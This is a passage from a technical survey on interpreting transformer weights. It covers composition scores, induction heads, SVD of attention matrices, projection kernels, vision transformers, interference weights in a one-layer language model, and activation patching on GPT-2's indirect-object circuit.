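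| Attended token to next-token scores | W_U W_OV W_E | The effect of attending to a token on the prediction |
| Attended token to MLP neuron | W_in W_OV W_E | The effect of attending to a token on the neuron |
| MLP neuron to next-token scores | W_U W_out | The neuron's effect on the prediction |
| Earlier head to a later head's keys | W_QK W_OV | The earlier head's effect on where the later one attends |

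Each product covers only the direct path between two components. In a deep model, a neuron also affects the prediction through later layers, and the direct paths overlap heavily. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so by layer 25 the neurons that have written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by about 100 to 1.

The last row of the table has residual stream coordinates at both ends, so a reader has to add W_E on each side to see it in terms of tokens. Elhage and colleagues first reduced it to a single number, the composition score:

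score = ‖W_QK W_OV‖ / (‖W_QK‖ ‖W_OV‖)

Here W_OV belongs to the earlier head and W_QK to the later one, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score is zero if nothing the earlier head writes affects the later head's keys. Even random matrices score slightly above zero, so the researchers subtracted the average score for random matrices of the same shape.

Similar scores measure how much an earlier head affects a later head's queries and values. Composition through queries or keys changes where the later head attends, while composition through values changes what it moves. In value composition, the two heads act as one virtual head with attention pattern A₂A₁ and OV matrix W_OV,₂ W_OV,₁. For example, two previous-token heads in successive layers form a virtual head that attends two tokens back. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, which gives 9,504 pairs of heads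 in different layers, and longer chains are even more numerous. Elhage and colleagues ran their two-layer model and found that virtual heads contributed little to its predictions, so they left them out of their analysis. That shortcut may not work in larger models.

### Induction heads

Composition through keys turned out to be important in this two-layer model. One head in the first layer attends mainly to the previous token. Several heads in the second layer use its output in their keys, and Elhage and colleagues call them induction heads. Suppose the text contains "Harry Potter", and later "Harry" appears again:

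1. At the first "Potter", the previous-token head attends to "Harry" and adds information about that token to the stream of "Potter".
2. At the second "Harry", the induction head forms a query from the current token and compares it with the keys of earlier tokens. The key of "Potter" now contains "Harry", so it matches.
3. The induction head attends to "Potter", and its OV matrix raises the score of "Potter" as the next token.

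If there is no earlier match, the head attends to a marker at the start of the text and has almost no effect. A one-layer model can also copy "Potter", but only if "Potter" is plausible after "Harry" in general. The induction head doesn't have this limit, because it looks up what followed "Harry" earlier in the same text.

This account makes a prediction about the weights. If the previous-token head puts all its attention on token j − 1, the relevant part of the attention score from token i to token j is:

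tᵢᵀ (W_Eᵀ W_QK W_OV W_E) tⱼ₋₁

The product in brackets is a table whose rows and columns both correspond to tokens. It should give high scores to pairs of identical tokens, so its eigenvalues should be mostly positive. The eigenvalues of the induction head's expanded OV matrix should be mostly positive too. Both predictions held for all the induction heads in the model. The researchers had chosen these heads partly for their large composition scores, but a large score doesn't determine the signs of the eigenvalues, so the check could have failed.

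Elhage and colleagues had also looked at attention patterns on ordinary text, where a head that relies on common phrases might seem to perform induction. They therefore ran the model on a sequence of random tokens from the vocabulary, repeated three times. The usual statistics of language don't help with such a sequence, but the induction heads still attended to the tokens that had followed earlier copies of the current one. This is strong evidence about what the heads do, and how they do it can be worked out from the weights.

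After publication, the researchers found that a bug in their software for multiplying large matrices had made the composition scores wrong. For composition through keys, the software had measured something closer to the overlap between the directions an earlier head writes to and the directions from which a later head builds its queries. That overlap is especially large for a previous-token head and an induction head, so the original diagram showed this connection clearly and filtered out others. The corrected diagram still includes it, but also shows that two of the induction heads depend on a head that attends to the last several tokens. The error had made the model look simpler than it was, but it affected only one diagram and did not affect the test on random tokens.

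### Joining split words in GPT-2

These small models have no MLP layers, which hold about two-thirds of the parameters in an ordinary transformer. In GPT-2 small, only the first attention layer receives token vectors that no earlier layer has changed. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) uses this fact to study how the model begins to reassemble words it receives in pieces.

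GPT-2 adds a position vector p to each token vector e, so multiplying out the attention score gives the four combinations of token and position from the previous section. GPT-2 also adds constants to its queries, which give two more terms that depend only on the attended token or its position:

s = (eᵢᵀWeⱼ + pᵢᵀWpⱼ + pᵢᵀWeⱼ + eᵢᵀWpⱼ) / (σᵢσⱼ) + (bᵀeⱼ + bᵀpⱼ) / σⱼ

Here W is the head's QK matrix and b comes from the constant in the queries. The σ's come from layer normalization. In the first layer they depend only on a token and its position, so the weights determine them too. In deeper layers they depend on the whole text.

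The first term compares tokens with tokens. Kamoda and colleagues fixed the current token as "iens" and calculated this term for all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. " sap" scored highest in two of the 12 heads, as in "sapiens". In one of these, head 7, "Al" came second, as in "Aliens". For the current token " Jackson", the same head's top matches included " Peter", " Jesse" and " Michael". In head 1, the highest scores were for tokens attending to copies of themselves, which does not help join different tokens.

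To test what the heads do in general, beyond a few good examples, Kamoda and colleagues compared the scores with the frequency of adjacent token pairs in a large collection of web text. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, head 7 averaged 0.88 and head 1 averaged 0.40. This step required data but still not running GPT-2.

Joining pieces also requires attending to nearby tokens, because a distant " sap" has nothing to do with "iens". Of the two terms that depend only on position, one rises steadily toward the current token, and the other oscillates but is also high nearby. After softmax, their sum puts most of the attention on the closest tokens. Kamoda and colleagues ran the model on web text and measured the attention from the 500th token. Attention fell off with distance much as the position terms predicted in head 7, but not in head 1. They attribute the difference to head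 1's preference for identical tokens, which is strong enough to outweigh position.

The weights explain both parts of head 7's behavior, and they also show why the prediction for head 1 failed. But Kamoda and colleagues did not find what turns this attention off for words that are already a single token, and the QK matrix does not show how later layers combine the pieces. The separation into terms also depends on GPT-2's position vectors. A model with rotary encoding would need a separate matrix for each offset.

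### Heads throughout larger models

In later layers, a head's input has already passed through other components, so calculating its effect on tokens from W_E is an approximation. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, tested how good the approximation is in six language models, the largest being Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters. They expanded every head's OV matrix to the vocabulary and looked up pairs of tokens with a known relation, such as a country and its capital. The pair "France" and "Paris" counted as a success if "Paris" was among the 10 tokens that attending to "France" raised most, or among the top 25 in the Llama models, which have a larger vocabulary. They classed a head as implementing a relation if at least 15% of the pairs succeeded. This threshold is well above chance, because a random head would rarely place the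 right token in the top 10 out of 50,000.

Elhelo and Geva then ran the models on short prompts to see which tokens each head promoted. When each head could attend only to the word in question, the scores from weights in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 correlated with the scores from activations at 0.71 to 0.95 for most relations. With normal attention, many correlations hardly changed, but the correlation for giving a word's last letter fell from 0.67 to 0.36. The surrounding text can evidently change what some heads do.

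Removing heads provided a further test. In one model, removing the heads whose weights linked them to capitals reduced accuracy at naming capitals from 97% to zero, while removing random heads reduced it only to 95%. Accuracy on other tasks stayed at about 90%. The heads for comparatives, such as "taller" from "tall", were less specialized. Removing them reduced accuracy on comparatives from 91% to 20%, and on other tasks from 92% to 63%.

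Reading OV matrices this way works far beyond toy models. It identifies what a head would promote if it attended to a particular token, but not when the head attends to that token, which depends on the QK matrix and the rest of the text. It is also most informative for relations between single tokens. To look for functions that nobody had listed in advance, Elhelo and Geva had a separate language model describe each head's most prominent mappings. This produced descriptions for 62% of the heads in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B.

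### Splitting a head into singular directions

A head may have several functions, in which case a single description of its matrix would be wrong. Singular value decomposition, or SVD, splits any matrix into simpler ones. For a QK matrix in GPT-2 small, it gives:

W_QK = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σ₆₄u₆₄v₆₄ᵀ

The σ's are singular values, which are never negative, and are unrelated to normalization. The u's are at right angles to one another, and so are the v's. Each term adds σ(xᵢ·u)(v·xⱼ) to the attention score, and this contribution is large when the attending token points along u and the attended token along v. The full matrix has 768 × 768 entries, but queries and keys have only 64 numbers each, so there are at most 64 pairs of directions to interpret. *SVD-Attention* (2026) raises the question of whether real inputs use all these pairs, which can't be determined from the weights alone.

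Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, applied SVD to the QK and OV matrices of every head in GPT-2 small, and to its MLP layers. The decomposition used only the weights, but choosing which directions to read also required examples of a task. They gave each direction a coefficient between 0 and 1 and trained the coefficients on these examples to keep the model's predictions close to the originals while making most coefficients small.

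In one task, indirect object identification, the model has to finish a sentence with the right name. After "Jerry and Mary went to the school. Mary gave a raspberry to", the answer is "Jerry". Ahmad and colleagues kept only about 9% of the directions. The reduced model's accuracy was 70%, compared with 79% for the original, and the two models made the same prediction 77% of the time. On a task that involved choosing a larger number, they kept about 5% of the directions, but the predictions matched only 33% of the time.

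Keeping the directions with the largest singular values reproduced the model's behavior much less accurately than keeping the directions selected by training. Hamblin and colleagues had found the same problem with kernels in image networks, where the size of a weight was a poor guide to its importance for a particular neuron.

Ahmad and colleagues examined head 6 of layer 9, which earlier research had identified as important for this task. One direction separated names from actions, with average values of +3.5 for names and −4.4 for words such as "went" and "gave". Another responded strongly to names, and more strongly to their first mention than to later ones. The direction with the largest singular value responded to the first token in the text, whatever it was, with values 20 to 25 times those of other tokens. These interpretations are based on activations from the task's prompts, so they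 could change on other kinds of text.

The singular directions from SVD are also always at right angles to each other, which a model's features need not be. Superposition makes features overlap, and when a head compares several such features, no set of singular directions can match all of them. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal reason to expect singular directions to correspond to meaningful functions, and they tested only GPT-2 small. Some of the studies surveyed in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) start instead from features already found in activations.

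### Measuring affinity between heads

Singular values also affect the composition score. For example, an earlier head might write with strength 10 along direction a and strength 1 along direction b, while a later head reads one direction with strength 10 and another with strength 1.

| Later head reads | Directions in common | Composition score | Projection kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| a (strength 10) and c (strength 1) | a | 100/101 = 0.99 | 1 |
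| b (strength 10) and c (strength 1) | b | 10/101 = 0.10 | 1 |

The heads share one direction in both cases, but the composition score is ten times as high when the earlier head writes most strongly along that direction. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) argue in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* that this emphasis on strong directions obscures relationships between heads, and propose counting shared directions instead.

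In GPT-2 small, a head writes to a 64-dimensional part of the 768-dimensional residual stream. It reads its queries, keys and values from three other parts of the same size. The projection kernel compares two such parts:

PK = cos²θ₁ + cos²θ₂ + … + cos²θ₆₄

θ₁ is the smallest angle between any direction in one part and any direction in the other. θ₂ is the smallest among directions at right angles to that first pair, and so on. The result is 64 if the two parts are identical, zero if they are entirely at right angles, and about 64²/768 = 5.3 on average for random ones.

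Ignoring how strongly a head uses each direction is not obviously an improvement, because a direction the head barely uses has little effect. But the projection kernel recovered known connections better than the composition score in a two-layer model without MLP layers. The kernel was high only for the connections from two previous-token heads to the strongest induction head. The composition score was high for just one of these connections and relatively high for many unrelated pairs.

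Yamagiwa and colleagues ranked the 9,504 pairs of heads in GPT-2 small and checked whether the top pairs contained heads with known functions in the name task. They counted 36 of the model's 144 heads as known. The projection kernel scored 0.395 on average, where 1 would be perfect, compared with 0.265 for the composition score. It also did better on average in two other small language models. But for connections to a later head's values in GPT-2 small, it scored 0.289, while the best alternative scored 0.428. Researchers had labeled the known heads by running the models, mostly on one task, so a high score for a real connection that the task doesn't use would count as a mistake.

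The method also led to head 7 in layer 4, which earlier work had largely overlooked. Its weights showed that many earlier heads write to the directions it takes its values from, and many later heads read the directions it writes to. Yamagiwa and colleagues guessed that the head attends to its own position and passes on what is there. When they ran the model on text, nearly all of the head's attention did go to its own position. They don't know why the model needs such a head, since the residual stream would carry the information forward anyway.

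Here the weights suggested a hypothesis and a quick run of the model confirmed it. The projection kernel also missed some connections. Earlier experiments on the name task had found that induction heads affect the keys of certain later heads, but the overlap between their weights is small.

### Image transformers

The transformers described so far process text, which has no two-dimensional layout for weights to reflect. A vision transformer cuts images into square patches and treats each patch as a token. It is a better comparison with InceptionV1 because both models process images, but the vision transformer uses attention in place of convolution.

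In *Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers* (2024), Pan, Philip and colleagues applied SVD to the QK matrices of 16 vision transformers. Using only the weights, they calculated the cosine of the angle between the singular vectors u and v in each pair. A cosine of 1 means that patches attend to patches like themselves, zero means that they attend to patches with unrelated features, and a negative value means that they attend to opposites. The average cosine, weighted toward larger singular values, was high in early layers and tended to fall in later ones.

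It helps explain what Pan and colleagues had already found by running the models on 2,001 photographs, each showing a group of similar objects and one different object. In most of the models, patches in early layers attended mainly to the same kind of object, while patches in later layers attended more to other objects and the background. The trend depended on training. SimMIM, which learns to fill in hidden patches, instead attended more to similar patches in its last layers, but this tendency largely disappeared after further training on classification.

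The cosine shows whether a head matches similar features, but not which features it matches. Pan and colleagues investigated this by coloring each image patch according to how strongly its activation pointed along u or v. Many pairs had recognizable meanings, such as two parts of the same object or a foreground and its background. However, these pictures depend on activations from particular images. The weights of a convolution kernel between two curve detectors contain the arc, whereas a QK matrix has no axis for relative position, and its singular directions have no spatial shape without an image.

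The weights still contain some information about position. Many vision transformers add a position vector to each patch, so in the first layer a reader can multiply W_QK by these vectors to get a score for every pair of positions. With 14 × 14 = 196 patches, each head has 38,416 scores. If they depended only on relative position, as in a convolution, there would be only 27 × 27 = 729 different values, which would form a picture much like a kernel. Training may produce something close to this in some heads, but the architecture doesn't require it.

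In deeper layers, a reader needs activations to separate position from content. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) averages the activations at each position over 5,000 images and treats these averages as the position part and the remainder as content. It then measures how much each part contributes to the singular directions of the QK matrices in a vision transformer trained on labeled images and in DINOv2, which was trained without labels.

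Both networks have directions that deal almost purely with position. Some connect left to right or top to bottom, and others form waves across the image. These directions are the closest equivalent to the spatial patterns in a kernel, but most of the interaction between patches involves content, especially in deeper layers. Cordonnier and colleagues trained networks whose attention scores could depend only on position, and those networks learned grids of fixed offsets. The two networks here could also use content, and they relied mainly on it.

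Training also affects how much spatial structure survives. In DINOv2, the average vectors for the 256 positions keep the layout of the image in every layer, with neighboring patches next to each other on a roughly flat sheet. In the network trained with labels, the sheet collapses almost to a line by layer 5. Both networks use the same kind of attention, so attention alone can't explain the difference.

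## Interference between features in a transformer's weights

A transformer's MLP layers have no attention pattern and apply the same weights to every token in every text, much like a 1×1 convolution. If attention were the main obstacle to reading transformers, these layers should have been easier to read than the attention layers. Elhage and colleagues (2021) thought that less than a third of a transformer's parameters could be understood without understanding the MLP layers, because many attention heads also interact with them.

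### Labeling MLP neurons

MLP weights are hard to read partly because so many neurons are polysemantic. Recent work suggests that this problem is smaller than researchers had assumed, at least in late layers. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the neurons that make verbs agree with their subjects in Llama 3.1 8B, so that "The parents" continues with "are" and not "is". About 200 neurons, counted separately at each token, reproduced the model's behavior almost completely when the researchers set all the others to their average activations. Earlier comparisons had used the MLP layer's output, whose coordinates belong to the residual stream, and circuits in those coordinates were about 100 times larger. Neurons can evidently be useful units, but the researchers found these by running the model on example sentences and did not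 need to read the weights between them.

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) compared neurons with the features of transcoders. A transcoder is a sparse substitute for a network layer, trained to give the same output through more interpretable features. Many of these features closely matched single neurons, with input and output weights that pointed in nearly the same directions. In the late layers of Gemma models, such features accounted for 58% to 83% of all feature activations. A neuron's strongest activations were also about as easy to interpret as a transcoder feature's.

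However, the neurons were still polysemantic over their full range of activations, and few features in early layers matched a neuron. For 76% of the specific two-word phrases tested, the best transcoder feature was active on the phrase itself in its strongest example, while the best neuron was for almost none. A reader could therefore label many neurons in late layers by their strongest activations, but the same weights also apply to weaker activations, which the labels would not cover.

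### Three features in two dimensions

Even perfect labels would not remove interference between features. MLP layers and attention heads pass information to later layers through the residual stream, which has far fewer dimensions than the network has features. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons do little except free up space in the residual stream. The input and output weights of these neurons point in nearly opposite directions, so each neuron may detect what an earlier layer wrote and subtract it.

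Suppose a residual stream has two dimensions, and features for chess, weather and tax write to it. Each feature should raise the score of one token. The table gives the direction of each feature and token, and the virtual weight between each feature and each token, which is the dot product of their directions.

| | "pawn" (0.7, 0) | "rain" (0, 1) | "refund" (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (1, 0) | 0.7 | 0 | 0.6 |
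| Weather (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Tax (0.6, 0.8) | 0.42 | 0.8 | 1 |

This model works when only one feature is active at a time, because the right token has the highest score in every row. But the weight from weather to "refund" is larger than the weight from chess to "pawn". A reader who kept only the four largest weights would keep two meaningless ones and discard the only useful weight for chess.

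Choosing other directions can't remove this interference, because a table with zeros everywhere except the three useful weights would need a stream with three dimensions, and this one has two. When a layer connects two sets of neurons directly, each weight is a separate number that training can set to zero. But virtual weights are products of shared numbers, so training often can't change one without changing others.

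Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) includes a short note by Olah that calls this weight superposition. The note considers two layers that both hold overlapping features, with a weight matrix between them. If the ideal weight from feature k to feature l is W, its contribution to the virtual weight from feature i to feature j is:

W × (overlap of i and k) × (overlap of j and l)

The overlaps are dot products between feature directions. If two source features overlap by 0.8 and two target features by 0.5, an ideal weight of 1 between one source and one target adds 0.4 to the connection between the other two, which may have no purpose. Many such contributions can add up or cancel. Olah notes that interference between weights can sometimes be helpful, whereas interference between features always seems harmful.

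### The 2025 toy model

In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah and colleagues studied interference in networks whose correct weights they knew. They began with the kind of network that Elhage and colleagues (2022) had trained to compress and recover features. One such network had to pass 100 features, each active 2% of the time, through 20 dimensions and return them unchanged, so only 100 of its 10,000 virtual weights were useful. The researchers trained it twice from different random starting points. The useful weights were clearly positive both times, while the remaining weights were unrelated between the two networks. An earlier comparison of two one-layer language models had shown a similar pattern, which suggests that interference weights occur in real models too.

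The first network was too easy a test because, unlike in real models, its useful weights and interference weights did not overlap in size. The researchers therefore trained a second network to learn a random set of connections among 128 features, with only 16 dimensions between input and output. About 200 of its 16,384 virtual weights corresponded to real connections, and the two kinds of weights overlapped in size.

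Olah and colleagues considered two definitions of an interference weight. Under the first, interference is the difference between the observed weights and the ideal weights that the network would have without compression. Under the second, a weight is interference if setting it alone to zero doesn't raise the loss, the average penalty for wrong predictions. Applying either definition takes a lot of computation, since ten million features would have 100 trillion virtual weights between them.

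Measures that require less computation multiply each weight by a statistic for how often or how strongly its two features are active together. *Circuit Insights* (2025) argues that one such measure isn't fully based on weights, because its results depend on the dataset and can differ greatly from the original weights.

Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the second toy network in *Matryoshka attribution* and tested several measures on it. Weight size and the statistics that take little compute were much worse at identifying useful weights than gradients or a trained score for each weight. Keeping only the weights with the highest trained scores gave a lower loss than keeping all of them, as one would expect if the rest were harmful. However, to match the original results consistently, they had to freeze the weights that compress the features during training, a step Olah and colleagues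 had not described. Olah and colleagues had asked readers to treat their results as preliminary.

### A one-layer language model written out in full

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for interference weights in a trained transformer. The model has one layer with four attention heads, 1,024 MLP neurons and a 256-dimensional residual stream. It has no layer normalization, so multiplying its matrices gives exact virtual weights. The researchers replaced the MLP neurons with 4,096 transcoder features and added a correction for the transcoder's errors.

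They then wrote out every connection between these features, the vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and the 1,024 possible positions. The connections form six families.

| From | To | Virtual weights (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Current token or position | Next-token scores | 21.0 |
| Current token or position | MLP features | 21.0 |
| MLP features | Next-token scores | 16.8 |
| Attended token or position, four heads | Next-token scores | 83.9 |
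| Attended token or position, four heads | MLP features | 83.9 |
| Attending token or position, four heads | Attended token or position (QK) | 104.9 |

Together, the six families make up the model's 331 million virtual weights, more than 100 times the number of its parameters.

The model correctly completes the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after the token "IN". All three paths through the model give "E" a fairly high score, and together they make it the prediction. But each path alone gives a different token the highest score: " Mrs" for the direct path, "ely" for attention and "ATION" for the MLP layer. The largest direct weight from "IN" leads to "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data.

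The weight from "IN" to "utions" is the clearest evidence that attention is not the only obstacle to reading a transformer. It is part of the direct path, which involves neither attention nor the MLP layer. It connects two tokens, so polysemantic neurons and transcoder errors can't explain it either. The remaining explanation is the residual stream, which has to fit a table of 4,096 by 4,096 connections into 256 dimensions. Turner and colleagues see no reason why training would have made this weight large if it could have set it directly.

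### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues measured two properties of each weight. Its effectiveness is how much it changes the model's predicted probabilities, for better or worse. For a weight w that leads to a token's score, this is approximately:

effectiveness = ½ w² × average of s² p(1 − p)

Here s is the source's activation, which for "IN" is 1 when "IN" is the current token and 0 otherwise, and p is the probability the model gives the target token. A large weight can have almost no effect if its target is never plausible when its source is active.

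Helpfulness is the average rise in loss when one removes the weight. For the same kind of weight, it is:

helpfulness = average of [log(1 − p(1 − e^(−sw))) + sw, counting the last term only when the target token is correct]

The table applies both formulas to two invented weights from "IN", at a position where "IN" is the current token.

| | Weight | Probability of target | Effectiveness | Loss change on removal, target wrong | Loss change on removal, target correct |
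|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To an implausible token | 4 | 0.0001 | 0.0008 | −0.0001 | Never occurs |
| To a plausible token | 2 | 0.3 | 0.42 | −0.30 | +1.70 |

The second weight is half as large but about 500 times as effective. If its target is correct 30% of the time, removing the weight raises the loss by 0.30 on average, so the weight helps. The first weight does harm every time "IN" appears, but so little that changing it during training would barely lower the loss.

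In the real model, the weight from "IN" to "utions" is harmful, and it is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". Among these weights, the one to "T" ranks first by effectiveness and the one to "E" second. Size separates the weights much less well than effectiveness does. The median weight from "IN" is about a third as large as the largest, while the median effectiveness is a ten-thousandth of the maximum.

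Neither effectiveness nor helpfulness can be found from the weights alone. The researchers estimated effectiveness for all the virtual weights by running the model on 537 million tokens. Measuring helpfulness takes a lot of computation for many kinds of weight, so they measured it on a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, using a billion tokens.

### Large weights that mislead

The size of a weight is sometimes a useful guide. One transcoder feature is active on Chinese text, and its largest weights lead to the East Asian full stop and to pieces of Chinese characters. Another is active at the ends of words in French and other European languages, but its largest weights lead to tokens in Arabic script. Sorting the weights by effectiveness instead of size moves the Arabic tokens down the list, but still leaves some harmful weights among the helpful ones.

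A feature that is active on line breaks in computer code is harder to explain from its weights. It becomes active because of earlier code that the heads attend to. The weight from the line-break token is only weakly positive, and the weights from other whitespace tokens are the most negative of all, which prevents those tokens from activating the feature. The largest positive weights come from positions in the text, but positions also reach the feature through attention, and the researchers found by running the model that the two contributions nearly cancel. A reader who looked only at the large positive weights would wrongly conclude that the feature depends on a token's position, even though the weights are exact.

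### How many weights the model needs

If most virtual weights were interference, removing them might leave a network small enough to read. Turner and colleagues removed weights in order, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text.

| Share removed | Weights left | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 99 million | 0.0107 |
| 85% | 50 million | 0.0702 |

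A nat is the unit of loss when the loss is calculated with natural logarithms. A rise of 0.01 nats means the model gives the correct token about 1% less probability on average. Removing the smallest weights first did much more damage at every stage. But even with the better ordering, performance suffered badly when the researchers kept only 1% of the weights, roughly as many as the original model has parameters.

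Of the sampled weights, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness, 12.7% had no effect, and about 40% were harmful on average. Many of these averages were too close to zero to be sure of their sign, but tens of percent of the weights were helpful by a statistically significant margin. The harmful weights' combined effect on the loss was about a thirteenth of that of the helpful weights. In every family, the most effective helpful weight had at least ten times the effectiveness of any harmful weight.

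The researchers estimate that 2.43% of the weights account for 90% of the total helpfulness, and 13.6% account for 99%. The smaller share is the most encouraging number in the study for anyone who hopes to read the model, but it is still about 8 million weights, nearly three times the number of original parameters. The estimate is based on fewer than 200 sampled weights. It also assumes that the weights' effects add up, although removing many weights together could do more damage than the sum of their separate effects.

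Only about 1% of the toy model's virtual weights corresponded to real connections, so identifying and removing the interference would leave a small circuit. The language model also contained interference, and Turner and colleagues could remove much of it with little effect on the loss, but the remaining network was still dense. The two cases are not fully comparable, because the correct connections in the toy model were known, while in the language model the researchers could judge a weight only by its effect on the loss.

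Sorting weights with data also loses part of the appeal of studying weights, because effectiveness and helpfulness apply only to the texts used to measure them. On an unusual text, a source and target that were never relevant together in those texts might both matter, and the discarded weight between them would still be in the model. Olah and colleagues think safety research can probably ignore interference weights, but they say they are not fully convinced and the question needs serious scrutiny.

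### A better basis

Turner and colleagues suspect that tokens and transcoder features are the wrong units, or basis, for a sparse description of the model. They do not conclude that no such description exists. Suppose any of 1,000 tokens that end words can precede any of 1,000 tokens that begin words. Written token by token, this rule takes a million weights. If the units include "ends a word" and "begins a word", it takes one weight between them and 2,000 to assign the tokens to these groups.

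This reply is plausible, because many of the helpful weights could be repetitions of a few such rules, but it is untested. Researchers could use effectiveness and helpfulness to recognize a better basis, since most weights in it would be safe to discard, but neither gives a method for finding one. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that several of their transcoder features are polysemantic and that their four heads probably are too. In Anthropic's 2023 experiments with toy models, training spread individual attention rules over at least two heads when there were more incompatible rules than heads. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) divides the parameters themselves into new units, but Turner and colleagues expect similar interference between such units.

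The model is also very small, and its loss was still falling when training stopped, so longer training might have changed the share of harmful weights. Researchers had suspected interference in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a far larger model, but had not measured whether the suspect weights helped or harmed that model.

### Interference in convolutional networks

Image networks also have superposition. Examples include InceptionV1's car feature and the additional curve features that Gorton found. A kernel between two such features is a mixture of many kernels between neurons, so it could contain interference, as a virtual weight does. The interference might not look like noise, because a mixture of orderly kernels can be orderly too.

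InceptionV1 also has bottlenecks. The 5×5 branch of mixed3a reduces 192 channels to 16, a ratio of 12 to 1, compared with 16 tokens for every stream dimension in the model that Turner and colleagues studied. Training can't set all the expanded weights across such a bottleneck independently, so some of them may be interference. The kernels in the curve circuit were such expanded weights, yet their arcs were clear enough for a researcher to build a working copy. A bottleneck therefore doesn't always make the largest weights meaningless, but interference could still account for some of the smaller weights that the Circuits researchers left unexplained.

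Some polysemantic channels may be easier to untangle than the features of a language model. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) describes a method by Hesse and colleagues (2025) that splits such a channel into several, each responding to one concept, without retraining the network. It works by finding different patterns of activity in the earlier units that feed the channel. Where this succeeds, the connections that carry each concept to the channel must be distinguishable.

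Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that interference weights are one cause of adversarial examples, which are slightly altered inputs that make a network give a wrong answer. Image classifiers are well known for this weakness. The curve detectors' activations also sometimes changed sharply when researchers altered a drawing in barely visible ways, which would fit the hypothesis but could have other causes.

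All of this evidence is indirect. Gorton's study identifies features but does not measure how many of the weights between them are helpful or harmful. The equivalent of the 2026 experiment would be to write out the kernels between InceptionV1's features, remove them one at a time and record how the classification loss changes. Without such measurements, it is unclear whether InceptionV1 has fewer interference weights than a language model, or just as many but with effects small enough for readers to overlook.

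## Methods that follow activations through attention

A reader with a complete list of a transformer's useful virtual weights still would not know which positions connect on a given text, because the attention pattern is not among the weights. The simplest solution is to run the model on that text and record the pattern.

### Freezing attention patterns

Elhage and colleagues (2021) describe a thought experiment in which a researcher runs the model twice. On the first run, the researcher records every head's attention pattern. On the second, the model uses the recorded patterns instead of computing new ones, so the QK matrices have no effect. If the model has no MLP layers and we ignore layer normalization, the scores for the next token are then a linear function of the tokens. Each token contributes separately to the prediction, and a reader can work out its contribution from the OV matrices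 without considering the other tokens.

A frozen attention pattern is exact for the text it came from but can be badly wrong for a text that differs by one swap, as the earlier two-token example shows. In the context b, a, a, the head gave the three tokens 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11 of its attention. With that pattern frozen, the last token receives W_OV(0.79b + 0.21a), exactly as in the real model. If the first two tokens change places, making the context a, b, a, the frozen head gives b only 0.11 of its attention, while the real head would still give it 0.79.

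For some heads, the attention pattern may vary so little that freezing it hardly matters. Partway through training, *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?* (2026) permanently replaces the patterns of selected heads with fixed ones estimated from sample inputs, removes those heads' query and key weights, and continues training. The information these heads move still depends on the input through their values. For all other heads, a researcher who freezes the pattern must still explain why the head attends where it does.

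### Activation patching

Activation patching is an experiment in which a researcher runs a model on one text but replaces a chosen component's activation with its activation from another text. If the prediction changes, the component was supplying information that differs between the two texts.

The best-known example is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small performs indirect object identification, the name task on which later researchers tested singular directions and the projection kernel. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Across 100,000 prompts, the correct name scored an average of 3.56 higher than the repeated one, and it had the higher score 99.3% of the time.

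Ordinary patching mixes a head's direct effect with its effects through later heads. The researchers therefore developed a version called path patching:

1. Run the model on a normal prompt and record its activations.
2. Run it on a prompt with the same structure but three unrelated names, so that no name is the right answer.
3. Run the normal prompt again, replacing one head's output with the output from the three-name prompt. Make the replacement only on the direct paths to a chosen target, such as the final scores, and not on paths through other heads.
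4. Average the change in the score difference over many prompts. A large drop means that the head supplies information the target needs.

Working backward from the final scores, the researchers found three heads in layers 9 and 10 that caused a large drop when replaced. On average, these heads gave 59% of their attention to the correct name. To find out what the heads did with the name, the researchers multiplied the vectors of various names by each head's OV weight matrix and converted the result into token scores. The original name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The researchers called these heads name movers because they copy names.

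Patching next revealed four heads in layers 7 and 8 that affect the name movers' queries. Replacing the output of all four made the name movers attend more to the first "John". Repeating the procedure gave a circuit of 26 heads in seven classes.

| Class | Attends from | Attends to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | Token after first "John" | First "John" | Copy information about "John" forward |
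| Duplicate-token heads | Second "John" | First "John" | Mark "John" as repeated, and where |
| Induction heads | Second "John" | Token after first "John" | Same, by another route |
| S-inhibition heads | Last token | Second "John" | Turn name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | Last token | "Mary" | Raise the score of "Mary" |
| Negative name movers | Last token | "Mary" | Lower the score of "Mary" |
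| Backup name movers | Last token | Mostly names | Replace name movers if these are missing |

The induction heads show that knowing what a head's matrices can do may not be enough to tell what the model uses the head for. Induction heads normally raise the score of the token they attend to, which here would be the word after the first "John". In this circuit, later heads instead use the induction heads' output as a pointer to the position of "John".

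### Testing the indirect-object circuit

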